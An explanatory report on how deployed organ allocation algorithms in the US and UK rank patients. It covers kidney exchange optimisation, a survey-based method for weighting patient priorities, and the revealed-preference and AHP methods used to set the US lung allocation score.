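# What deployed organ allocation algorithms teach about eliciting and encoding public values

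## How organ allocation algorithms work and where values enter them

Organ allocation is the process of deciding which patient receives a donated organ, and there are never enough organs. In the United States about 100,000 people are on the waiting list, most of them for a kidney, while surgeons there performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). A computer ranks the waiting patients by written rules. Whoever writes the rules has to decide how much it should matter how close a patient is to death, how long the patient would live with the organ, and how long the patient has already waited. These decisions can't be made from medical data alone, and some of the bodies that write the rules have asked patients, clinicians or the general public to help.

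### Waiting lists and kidney exchanges

A waiting-list algorithm allocates organs from deceased donors. Each registered patient is a candidate, and for each organ the algorithm produces a match run, a ranked list of the candidates who could receive it.

Kidney exchange involves living donors. A healthy person can donate one kidney, but someone who volunteers for a spouse or sibling may be biologically incompatible with them. Two such pairs can solve this by swapping donors. The policy manual of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the US body that sets allocation policy, provides for two-way swaps, three-way swaps and chains (OPTN, 2024). A chain starts with a donor who has no particular patient in mind. That donor's kidney goes to a patient in one of the pairs, that pair's donor gives to a patient in the next pair, and so on.

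When patients swap donors, the algorithm has to compare whole sets of swaps and pick one set, because ranking patients one by one can miss better combinations. Suppose Anna and her donor could swap with either Ben's pair or Carla's. Choosing Ben's pair leaves Carla without a transplant, even if a three-way swap would have served all three patients.

### One match run, from donor to surgeon

In the US, a match run begins when an organ procurement organisation, the nonprofit that recovers organs in a region, enters the donor's details into the national matching system. The system removes candidates whose size or blood type rules the organ out, and hospitals can also screen out some offers in advance, such as organs from donors with hepatitis C. The system then ranks the remaining candidates, and the procurement organisation must offer them the organ in that order.

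A hospital then has one hour from the first notification to look at the donor's data and enter either a refusal or a "provisional yes". Once the donor information is complete, the hospital whose candidate is first has an hour to give a final answer. If it refuses, the offer moves down the list, and each hospital that entered a provisional yes has 30 minutes to answer after learning that its candidate is now first. If a hospital doesn't answer in time, the procurement organisation may go on to the next candidate. Even after a hospital accepts, the surgeon or physician in charge makes the final decision whether to transplant. A hospital that changes its mind must release the organ for other candidates and give the OPTN a reason. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs the equivalent process in the UK. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets a single limit of 45 minutes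 for liver offers.

A candidate's rank thus determines when the hospital hears about an organ, but not whether the patient gets it. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told the Associated Press (in an article carried by ABC News) that a large study of kidney transplants found about a 16-fold variation between centres in how quickly a patient receives a kidney, partly because some surgeons will use kidneys that others turn down.

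### Points and categories

The ranking can work in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to put values into it. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2019) described both for an OPTN committee that was about to redesign lung allocation.

In a points system every candidate gets a score:

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each term stands for one attribute, a fact about the candidate or the offer such as blood type or travel time. The weight w is the maximum number of points the attribute can contribute. The rating r, between 0 and 1, is the share of those points the candidate earns. A rating scale determines how the raw fact is converted into r.

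Alcorn invented candidates and weights to show the arithmetic. Candidate D is gravely ill, with a Lung Allocation Score (LAS) of 90, the measure of medical priority then in use. D's blood type is compatible with the donor's but not identical. Candidate E has an LAS of 30 and the same blood type as the donor.

| Attribute | Weight | D's rating | D's points | E's rating | E's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
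| Medical priority (LAS) | 40 | 0.90 | 36 | 0.30 | 12 |
| Time the organ spends without blood supply | 20 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Age group (children favoured) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood type (identical favoured) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Ease of placing the organ | 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Immune system that rejects most donors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting time | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
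| Total | 100 | | 54.25 | | 33.12 |

D wins easily, but under the rules in force in 2019, E would have received the offer first. Those rules sorted candidates into categories by distance zone, age and blood type, and compared medical priority only within each category. Within a zone, candidates whose blood type was identical to the donor's came before those whose type was only compatible, so a 60-point gap in the LAS made no difference. To reproduce that rule for every possible pair of candidates, a points system would have to give blood type more than 91 points, the most the other six attributes can supply together, and a committee seems unlikely to choose that weight deliberately.

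The old lung rules produced other results of this sort. If a zone boundary ran between two hospitals, a candidate with an LAS of 38 on the near side came ahead of D on the far side, even when the organ would take two hours to reach either of them. Inside a category, the rules had the opposite problem of letting tiny differences in LAS decide the order. The OPTN calculated the score to 16 decimal places, so a candidate who had joined the list the day before with 38.03 went ahead of one who had waited five years with 38.01.

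The OPTN's 2024 manual still sorted adult heart candidates into numbered categories, called statuses, largely by the kind of life support they were on. Categories are appealing because a clinician can read a patient's status off the chart, which isn't possible with a sum of seven terms. But a category system also contains weights, which are extreme and which nobody has written down.

### Four goals that pull apart

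Most attributes in an allocation rule serve one of four goals. Urgency favours the candidate who is most likely to die soon without a transplant. Benefit favours the candidate who would gain most from one, which US policy usually measures by the expected outcome after surgery. Equity covers access for people who would otherwise struggle to get a transplant, such as children or patients whose immune systems would reject organs from most donors. Efficiency means placing organs quickly, cheaply and without waste.

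Alcorn took these goals from the Final Rule, the federal regulation that governs the OPTN. As of June 2026, its allocation section (eCFR, *Allocation of organs*) requires policies to seek the best use of donated organs, avoid waste and futile transplants, and promote patient access and efficient placement. Policies must also rank patients from most to least medically urgent and distribute organs over as broad an area as feasible. When the government first issued the rule, it described the aim in the Federal Register (1998) as equal chances for patients of equal medical status, wherever they live.

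The regulation's goals conflict, but it does not state how much of one to give up for another. For example, two more of Alcorn's invented candidates are nearly alike, except that F has an LAS of 70 and is three hours from the lungs, while C has an LAS of 38 and is two hours away. Urgency favours F, but benefit and efficiency favour C because long journeys cost more and can damage the organ. With the weights in the table, F scores 38.04 and C scores 33.20. Raising the weight on time without blood supply from 20 to 40, with everything else unchanged, puts C ahead by about two points.

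### Where value judgements enter

Weights are the obvious place to look for values, but a good deal has happened before anyone sets them.

Policymakers decide in advance which attributes an allocation algorithm may use. OPTN policy forbids any influence from race, ethnicity, sex, religion, national origin, financial status or political pressure, and candidates' citizenship and residency status may not count either. Where a patient lives or is listed may affect allocation only as far as the Final Rule's other aims require it, so distance counts through travel time and cost. The attributes used can also change. *Policies* (2025), a list of changes kept by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, includes the October 2024 removal of race and hepatitis C from the index for grading donor kidneys.

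The choice of which outcome to predict matters just as much, though it tends to look technical. The LAS combined predictions of survival on the waiting list and survival after transplant into one number. As long as they stay combined, the formula for that number sets the balance between urgency and outcome, and changing the weights in the table cannot alter it. Alcorn left open whether to separate the two predictions. In the UK, the experts who redesigned liver allocation were asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. They recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, which is a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without one. They might well have recommended a different score if they had been given different goals.

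Alcorn acknowledged that how to weight the attributes against each other is a "values laden" question, not a clinical one. He proposed either inferring the weights from past decisions or asking people to state them in structured experiments. His test was that a committee repeating the exercise a year later with the same data should reach the same result, since otherwise the weights reflect the personal preferences of whoever was on the committee.

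How much turns on this is clear from another invented candidate, A, a child with an LAS of 38 who is close to the donor. With 20 points available for age, A scores a little over 60 and goes ahead of D, who has an LAS of 90. With 10 points for age, D goes first. (Alcorn's table credits A with more waiting-time points than the weight allows, but correcting that does not alter either result.)

Values enter the rating scales as well as the weights, although Alcorn wanted to set the scales from clinical and operational evidence and confine values to the weights. No clinical evidence shows how much higher five years of waiting should be rated than three, and he relied on consensus for attributes of this kind. Using a linear scale is also a value judgment. In his example, a rise in the LAS from 30 to 40 counts exactly as much as a rise from 80 to 90.

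Allocation systems also have constraints that no number of points can override. Some are medical, like the screen for blood type, and others are decisions about priority. When an adult donor in the UK has died by brain-stem criteria, NHSBT offers the liver first to super-urgent patients, then to patients with hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer), then to those who need a liver together with an intestine, heart or lung. Ordinary adult candidates, ranked by the benefit score, come next. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go instead to the transplant centre that covers the donor's zone, which may choose any of its own patients. In the US, the Final Rule protects a hospital's right to decline an offer, and no allocation policy can remove that right.

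### Who may change the rules

The US system grew out of the success of cyclosporine, an anti-rejection drug developed through the 1970s that made transplants far more likely to work. Demand rose suddenly, but there was no national system for sharing organs, and the public worried about fairness, as the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025) recounts. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) to keep a national list and match organs to patients by computer. In 1988 Congress also required the network to set medical criteria for allocation and let the public comment on them. Both requirements remain in the current statute, which appears in OpenJurist's *Organ procurement and transplantation network*.

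The OPTN's board of directors writes the allocation policies. The Final Rule requires about half of the board's members to be transplant surgeons or physicians, and at least a quarter to be transplant candidates, recipients, donors or family members (eCFR, *The OPTN*).

The board must send allocation policies to the Secretary of Health and Human Services at least 60 days before they are due to start, and they are not enforceable until the Secretary approves them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *OPTN policies* (2011). The Secretary can direct the board to revise a policy that conflicts with the act or the rule. Anyone may send the Secretary a written complaint about an existing policy, which normally stays in force during the review.

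The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency within the Secretary's department, oversees the OPTN day to day. A single nonprofit, the United Network for Organ Sharing, held the contract to run the OPTN from 1986, and for most of that time the two shared a board. A 2023 law opened the work to several contractors, and HRSA then separated the OPTN's board from the nonprofit. *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System to Improve Outcomes*, from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), describes the national election that AIR ran as a contractor to choose an entirely new board of 35.

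These powers are used regularly. HRSA lists sixteen OPTN policy changes that took effect in 2023. One of them, in September, altered how blood type counts in lung allocation, six months after the new lung score began to be used to rank candidates.

The UK arrangement is more compact. NHSBT's Liver Advisory Group writes the liver policy, and NHSBT's clinical audit and risk group approves it and reviews it every year. Patient groups discuss the principles at annual meetings.

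### How much the public had to do with it

The allocation systems that supply most of the evidence on public values differ widely in how much they rely on public input. Experts built the UK liver score. A working unit set up in November 2013 compared several ways of offering livers and made its recommendation a year later. The US rules for deceased-donor kidneys came out of a long public consultation, much of which was an argument over age and expected benefit. For US lungs, the OPTN ran a structured exercise in which patients, clinicians and others compared allocation goals with one another, and the results informed the score in use since March 2023. For kidney exchange, researchers surveyed members of the public about which patients should come first and turned the answers into priorities, but tested them only in simulation.

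## Using a public survey to set priorities in kidney exchange

A kidney exchange chooses a whole set of swaps at once, so any priority for one kind of patient has to be expressed as a weight in an optimisation problem. Whether the weight changes the chosen set depends on which other swaps are possible.

### The clearing problem

The standard model of an exchange is a graph in which each node is a patient-donor pair. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A swap is a closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, in which every donor gives one kidney and every patient receives one. Exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs, because the operations have to happen at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Chains fit the same model if the donor who starts the chain is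 paired with an imaginary patient who needs nothing.

Clearing the exchange means choosing cycles and chains that don't overlap. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, write this as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

maximise Σ w_c x_c, subject to Σ x_c ≤ 1 over the cycles and chains that contain v, for every pair v

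The unknown x_c is 1 if the exchange selects cycle or chain c and 0 otherwise. The weight w_c is the sum of the weights of the transplants in c. The constraint prevents any pair from being in more than one selected cycle or chain. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the solution maximises the number of transplants. Once an exchange allows cycles of three, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large pool. Exchanges solve it with specialised software.

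Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla, the invented patients from the previous section, have no three-way swap available. Anna has blood type A and a type B donor, while Ben and Carla each have type B and a type A donor. Anna's pair can swap with Ben's (x₁) or Carla's (x₂), so the program maximises (w_Anna + w_Ben)x₁ + (w_Anna + w_Carla)x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. With equal weights, either swap gives two transplants, and whether Ben or Carla gets a kidney depends on details of the software. If Ben's weight is higher than Carla's by any amount, Ben gets it.

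A four-pair example that Freedman and colleagues give is harder, because the number of transplants differs. The names here are added.

| Patient | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | AB | O |
| Ella | O | A |
| Femi | A | AB |
| Grace | O | AB |

Dev's donor can give to Ella, Ella's donor to Femi, and Femi's donor to Dev, which makes three transplants. Alternatively, Dev and Grace can swap donors, which makes two. Dev gets a kidney either way, so the choice is whether Grace gets one or Ella and Femi do.

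### How deployed exchanges set their priorities

The national programme that the OPTN runs in the US settles such choices with points. Every possible transplant starts with 100, a table adds more, and the algorithm selects the set of exchanges with the highest total. These are the main entries:

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Any match | 100 |
| Each day registered in the programme | 0.07 |
| Candidate and donor registered by the same hospital | 75 |
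| Candidate under 18 at registration | 100 |
| Candidate once donated an organ while alive | 150 |
| Candidate's blood type: O, B, A, AB | 100, 50, 25, 0 |
| Paired donor's blood type: AB, A, B, O | 500, 250, 100, 0 |
| Candidate incompatible with 80%, 95%, 98%, 100% of donors | 125, 500, 1,250, 2,000 |
| Candidate whose donor gave a kidney but who received none | 1,000,000 |

Most of the points go to people who are hard to match. A type O patient can only take a type O kidney, and a type AB donor can only give to a type AB patient. Some candidates are also highly sensitised, meaning they have antibodies that would attack most donors' organs. The last entry is technically a weight, but it would take about 300 of the highest-scoring ordinary matches to outweigh it, so in practice it works as a rule that such a patient comes first.

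With these points, and assuming nobody gets any others, Ella's transplant is worth 450, Femi's 625 and Grace's 700, so the programme chooses the three-way swap. But if Grace is also incompatible with 95% of donors, her transplant is worth 1,200, more than Ella's and Femi's combined, and the programme chooses two transplants instead of three.

Woodbury and Stewart explained why the committee behind the table allowed this in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, the proposal that went to public comment in 2015. They argued that transplanting hard-to-match pairs when the chance arises keeps them from making up a growing share of the pool. In June 2015, 56% of the programme's candidates were incompatible with at least 80% of donors. The rules then gave all of them the same 125 points, although someone who can accept one donor in fifty is much harder to match than someone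 who can accept one in five.

To choose the new points, a subcommittee with advisers from MIT and Carnegie Mellon looked at simulations, and OPTN researchers re-ran 136 past match runs under 24 sets of points. The subcommittee also considered a more ambitious design, software that would look ahead to future matches, allow for the chance that a match falls through, and learn the points from data on the pool to meet goals the committee had set. It postponed this design, partly because it did not yet know how to write a policy that explained the resulting priorities transparently to patients. Its working group surveyed 1,350 transplant professionals, 543 of whom responded, about what kept hospitals from taking part (some were keeping their easy-to-match pairs for themselves). Nobody asked the public which patients should come first, although anyone could comment on the proposal for two months.

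The board approved the points in December 2015, but they did not take effect until 24 October 2019, according to OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019). The 2024 manual had the same point values. HRSA's list of policy changes up to November 2025 includes new kidney exchange rules on blood type matching and on re-evaluating donors, but no change to the points.

The UK scheme doesn't add everything into one total. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), in force since April, sets out five objectives for its quarterly matching runs, and each one only breaks ties left by those above it:

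1. Get as many two-way exchanges as possible, counting any three-way exchange that has a workable two-way swap inside it.
2. Get as many transplants as possible.
3. Use as few three-way exchanges as possible.
4. Have as many of those three-way exchanges as possible contain a two-way swap.
5. Get the highest total match score.

The number of transplants is therefore not quite the top priority in the UK either. NHSBT presumably puts two-way swaps first because, if a transplant in a three-way exchange falls through, a two-way swap within it can still go ahead. In the four-pair example, Dev and Ella could swap directly if blood type were the only obstacle, so both solutions tie on the first objective. The second objective then selects the three-way exchange, however hard Grace is to match.

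The match score applies only at the fifth step. A patient gets 50 points for each earlier run they have taken part in, up to 50 for sensitisation, up to 15 for a good tissue match, and 3 if the two donors' ages are less than 20 years apart. Missing out in one quarterly run therefore earns as many points as being incompatible with every donor. The US table gives 2,000 points for being incompatible with every donor, as many as a patient would earn by waiting 78 years. Expert committees chose both sets of numbers, and it's hard to believe that the two valued waiting the same way.

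NHSBT has also had to decide when a single patient should take priority over a chain. By default, it uses a donor with no particular recipient in mind to start a chain, which can produce two or three transplants. Before the January and July runs, however, it first offers the kidney to any matching patient in the highest-priority tier of the national waiting list. It no longer does this before the April and October runs, and its kidney advisory group will review that decision in February 2027.

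### Asking people which attributes should count

Freedman and colleagues called the usual way of setting weights opaque and ad hoc. That is a little harsh on the OPTN, which publishes its table and documented how it tested the values. However, *KPD system priority points updated*, the UNOS notice announcing the new points to hospitals, called them "behind-the-scenes". The stronger complaint is that a committee's points reflect the committee's values. Freedman and colleagues wanted to know whether weights could come from ordinary people instead. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues first presented the method at an AI conference in 2018, and the 2020 paper of the same title extends it.

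The researchers first asked which facts about a patient should count. They ran surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, recruiting people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One hundred participants read a short description of the kidney waiting list, then each named four attributes that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to.

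Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and dropped anything the existing algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. Age came up 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 mentions for and 5 against, and general health unrelated to the kidneys had 44 for and 9 against. Far fewer answers mentioned having dependents (18), criminal record (9), expected future (8), contribution to society (7) or attitude (6). The researchers kept the three most-mentioned categories.

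People answer an open question like this with what comes to mind, and they might accept other factors they didn't mention. Freedman and colleagues noted that perhaps 30 participants would have accepted criminal record as a factor if asked directly. They had also used age as an example in the instructions, which probably inflated its count. Only 8 answers mentioned life expectancy or quality of life after surgery, although expected benefit is one of the main goals of real allocation policy. Some people who wrote "age" may have meant expected benefit.

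### From choices to scores

For the next survey, the researchers reduced each attribute to two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 participants saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices.

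The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired choices into scores (developers also use it to train language models on human comparisons). Each profile i has a score p_i, and the probability that a participant picks i over j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The fitted scores are those that make the actual answers as probable as possible. If n_ij people compare i with j, and K_i is the number of times people choose i across all comparisons, then taking the logarithm of that probability and setting its derivative to zero gives one equation for each profile:

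K_i = Σ n_ij × p_i / (p_i + p_j), summed over every other profile j

So the scores have to reproduce each profile's total number of wins, but not the result for each pair. Freedman and colleagues illustrate the method with three patients and 100 choices per pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. The fitted scores are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59 wins. Each prediction is off by one, but a's total is 135 in both the data and the model. Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, so the top score can be fixed at 1.

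For the eight profiles, the results were as follows:

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | past skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | past skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | past skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
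| 70 | heavy | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | past skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The researchers also fitted a version that builds each patient's score from the three attributes. Being 70 multiplies the score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and past skin cancer by 0.29, so heavy drinking counts against a patient more than past skin cancer does. The published table appears to list these scores against the wrong profiles, so the factors given here are the ones that make the numbers multiply out.

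The scores measure how widely people agree, not how much moral value each patient has. The top profile's score is about four times the next one's because, under the model, roughly four people in five would choose it over the next. If every participant had preferred the top patient only slightly, the ratio would have been infinite. Freedman and colleagues likewise note that their scores don't imply that saving the top patient is four times as important as saving the next.

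### Breaking ties in a simulated exchange

Participants had only chosen between one patient and another, so Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to let the scores determine whether one favoured patient should outweigh two others. Their algorithm first solves the integer program with every weight set to 1 and records the number of patients who get a kidney, Q. It then solves the program again with the survey scores as weights and a constraint that at least Q patients must receive a transplant. The algorithm can therefore use the scores to choose between Ben and Carla, but not to choose Grace over Ella and Femi.

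The researchers tested these weights only in a simulated exchange, never on real patients. They modelled the exchange on the US pool where possible. Pairs arrived and left each day, the algorithm ran daily, and each planned transplant had a 50% chance of going ahead, since many real matches fail at the last minute. They ran 20 simulations of five years each, with and without the survey scores.

Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs. Without the scores, the match rate was roughly the same for every profile. Using the scores made the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as likely to be matched as the lowest. Match rates rose substantially for the three highest-scoring profiles and fell substantially for the three lowest.

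Nearly all of this change affected pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Other pairs find matches easily, so an algorithm that puts them last still usually matches them. Hard-to-match pairs compete for a few openings, so a tie-break can decide whether a patient gets a kidney. The OPTN's points are meant to help these patients by giving them priority as a group, whereas the survey scores would sort them by age, drinking and health.

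Freedman and colleagues expected this pattern to hold for other priorities and in real pools. They seem right about the mechanism, but they also concluded that little would change for everyone else, and that depends on how many patients are hard to match. They divided their pool by blood type, but in a pool like the OPTN's in 2015, where more than half the candidates were highly sensitised, everyone else might be a small group.

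### Why the order mattered more than the gaps

The researchers also replaced the scores with weights that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993. The matches hardly changed, and other weights in the same order gave similar results.

When two solutions differ by one patient, as with Ben and Carla, only the order of the profiles can matter. The gaps between the profiles' weights can also matter when tied solutions differ by several patients. Suppose one solution serves a patient with the top profile and a patient with the bottom profile, while another serves two patients with the second profile. The first solution wins by 1.00 to 0.47 under the survey scores, but the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 under the equal-step weights. Ties like this must have been too rare, or too evenly balanced, to affect the totals.

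The result is reassuring, since no one knows what the right gaps are, but it holds only because the scores were tie-breakers. The gaps could matter more if the scores counted in full, as the OPTN's points do. If Grace, from the earlier example, had the top profile, and Ella and Femi had the same profile except for a past skin cancer, her score of 1 would exceed their combined 0.47, and the exchange would carry out two transplants instead of three. With the equal-step weights, it would carry out three. One person's transplant would therefore depend on the size of a gap that reflects how much survey participants agreed and that none of them chose.

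Tie-breaking avoids this problem, but it builds in the value judgement that one more transplant always matters more than who gets it. Freedman and colleagues adopted that rule, but the OPTN committee evidently didn't accept it, at least for patients who may never get another chance at a transplant.

### Disagreement among participants

Using one set of scores for everyone hides how much people disagreed. According to the fitted scores, about 60% of participants would give the kidney to a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, and about 40% would choose the 70-year-old. A tie-break based on the scores always chooses the 30-year-old.

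Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to give the minority some influence. She used the same survey data, and a model economists developed to study consumer demand, to estimate how the importance of age, drinking and cancer varies across people. Whenever a new patient-donor pair enters the exchange, the algorithm draws one set of weights at random from the estimated distribution and uses it to value the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represent the views of a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's, and as before they only break ties.

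Freedman judged the results by where each recipient's profile ranked in the ordering drawn for that donor, with 1 the best and 8 the worst. Over 50 simulated five-year runs, the median of the average rank was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three algorithms matched about 62% of patients.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm that draws the weights also maximises them and so was almost bound to do best on a measure based on the same draws. The experiment does show that an exchange can let minority views prevail some of the time without losing transplants. Each profile's chances fell between those under the single set of scores and those under no priorities. The experiment doesn't show whether a patient would accept missing out on a kidney because of a random draw of someone else's opinions, although the usual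 way of breaking ties is also arbitrary.

### Who answered, and what they were allowed to count

The participants were people doing paid tasks online. In the pairwise survey they ranged from 19 to 70 years old and from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, but Freedman wrote that these participants are "assuredly not representative of society in general". Any who had a stake in kidney exchange were included only by chance. They took seven minutes on average to make all 28 choices, and later studies that repeated such questions and interviewed people about their answers raise doubts about how settled those choices are.

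The results on drinking have a different weakness. Participants in the open survey had approved of health behaviour as a broad category, and the researchers chose alcohol to represent it. Drinking had a large effect on the scores, but it's unclear why. Some participants may have wanted to hold patients responsible for their illness, while others may have assumed that a heavy drinker would do worse after surgery. A policymaker would need to know which, because although drinking isn't on the OPTN's list of forbidden influences, a rule that penalised past behaviour that didn't affect outcomes would be hard to defend under the Final Rule, which refers to medical urgency, benefit and access but not to blame.

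Age has more precedent in real policy. The OPTN programme gives extra points to children, and NHSBT will not offer a kidney from a donor with no particular recipient in mind to anyone 30 or more years older than the donor. Neither programme favours a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old anywhere near as strongly as the survey's respondents did.

Asking people first which attributes are legitimate offers some protection against bias. Most participants rejected race, so the profiles didn't include it and it couldn't directly affect the scores. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that subtler bias could still get in. Any attribute that is more common in one group than another could introduce it.

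The researchers also said that their study was a proof of concept and that they did not advocate using its weights in a real exchange. A real system would need to distinguish more than two ages. People making the judgements should be able to ask an expert what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects, and patients, donors and hospital staff would all need a say. The researchers were less sure how to balance those groups, noting that medical training doesn't especially help anyone decide how much it matters that a patient has small children.

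Neither the OPTN programme nor the UK scheme has adopted weights from this survey or any like it, and no other exchange is known to have done so. Technical difficulty does not explain this, since Freedman and colleagues only had to add one constraint and run the software a second time. An exchange that wanted to use public weights would still have to decide whose answers count, which attributes the weights may reflect, and whether using them may ever prevent someone from getting a transplant.

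## How the US lung allocation score got its weights

In 2020, patients and professionals compared the goals of lung allocation in an exercise that, unlike the kidney exchange survey, influenced how real candidates are ranked. The OPTN's lung committee drew on their answers when it set the weights of the composite allocation score (CAS), in use since 9 March 2023.

### Replacing 36 categories with one score

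For lungs from an adult donor, the old rules had 36 categories, and the nearest distance zone reached 250 nautical miles from the donor. In December 2018 the OPTN board chose continuous distribution, which replaces such categories with a single score, as the future framework for all organs. Lungs went first partly because the Lung Allocation Score (LAS) already contained formulas predicting survival with and without a transplant, according to *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing for the board's vote on 6 December 2021.

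The LAS gave survival without a transplant twice the weight of survival with one. The new score gives each prediction its own weight, so the committee had to decide their relative weights again, along with the weights for everything else. It began with an estimate of the weights implicit in the old rules and an exercise to find out what weights people wanted.

### Estimating the weights in the old rules

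Revealed preference analysis infers what people value from what they choose. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) applied this method to a computer program's rankings of transplant candidates. They took 6,466 of these rankings, known as match runs, made in 2018 for adult donors' lungs, with an average of 402 candidates each. They then looked for a points formula that would put the candidates in nearly the same order.

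Their model, a rank-ordered logit, gives each candidate a score v and treats the ranking as a series of choices. The probability that candidate j comes first is

P(j first) = exp(v_j) / Σ exp(v_k), summed over all candidates k on the match run

The model then removes that candidate, applies the same formula to the rest to fill second place, and continues down the list. When there are only two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney study, with exp(v) in place of p. The researchers assumed that v was a weighted sum of four attributes and found the coefficients that made the 2018 rankings most probable. To see how much each attribute mattered, they calculated the largest difference it could make to a candidate's score.

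| Attribute | Coefficient | Range in the data | Largest difference | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −0.007 per nautical mile | 0 to 4,415 | 30.907 | 81% |
| Medical priority (LAS) | 0.040 per point | 0 to 96 | 3.849 | 10% |
| Blood type | 1.008 if identical to the donor's, −1.008 if not | | 2.016 | 5% |
| Age | −1.601 if under 12 | | 1.601 | 4% |

The committee repeatedly returned to the 81%, but that number depends heavily on the longest distance in the data. Surgeons rarely transplant lungs from more than 3,000 nautical miles away. If the longest distance had been 1,000 nautical miles, the same coefficients would have given distance a 48% share. The result is more robust when stated as an exchange rate. One LAS point was worth 0.040 / 0.007, or about 5.7 nautical miles, regardless of the longest distance in the data.

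Stewart and colleagues tested the formula on 2,359 of the match runs. On average, it put about nine in ten pairs of candidates in the same order as the old rules did (a Kendall's tau of 0.80). Many of the remaining differences came from the old rules' zone boundaries. Under those rules, a candidate with an LAS of 50 who was 200 miles away ranked ahead of one with an LAS of 90 who was 251 miles away. The formula reverses their order, giving the first candidate 1.608 and the second 2.851.

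These disagreements matter because the old rules never traded distance against other factors at a steady rate. Distance had no effect within a zone but was decisive between zones, and the coefficient of 0.007 blends the two. Stewart and colleagues also warned that the estimates might not match what policymakers had intended. The analysis was most useful as a benchmark that the committee could compare with the weights people said they wanted.

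### How the AHP turns comparisons into weights

To find those weights, the OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty proposed in the 1970s. A participant compares two criteria at a time, decides which is more important, and rates how much more on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal, 3 moderate, 5 strong, 7 very strong and 9 extreme (Kennedy, 2024, *Using Discrete Event Simulation to Optimise Donor Lung Allocation*, doctoral thesis, Newcastle University).

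Suppose a participant judges waiting list survival moderately more important than post-transplant survival and strongly more important than placement efficiency, and judges post-transplant survival moderately more important than placement efficiency. The answers go into a matrix, where each entry is the importance of the row divided by that of the column.

| | Waiting list survival | Post-transplant survival | Placement efficiency |
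|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list survival | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Post-transplant survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Placement efficiency | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the answers fitted together perfectly, every entry would equal the ratio of two weights, w_i / w_j. Multiplying the matrix A by the list of weights w would then return the same list multiplied by the number of criteria, n, so that Aw = nw. Real answers rarely fit together perfectly. The AHP therefore looks for the weights that satisfy

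Aw = λw

where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and scales them to add up to 1. With three criteria there is a shortcut that gives the same answer, which is to multiply the entries in each row and take the cube root. The row products are 15, 1 and 1/15, and their cube roots are 2.466, 1 and 0.405. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 64%, 26% and 10%.

The difference between λ and n measures how inconsistent the answers are with each other. The participant rated the first criterion three times as important as the second, and the second three times as important as the third. The first should therefore be nine times as important as the third, but the participant said five. Here λ is 3.039, so the consistency index, (λ − n) / (n − 1), is 0.019. The consistency ratio is this index divided by the average index for matrices filled in at random, which Saaty put at 0.58 for three criteria.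 The result is 0.03, which is acceptable because it is below Saaty's usual limit of 0.1.

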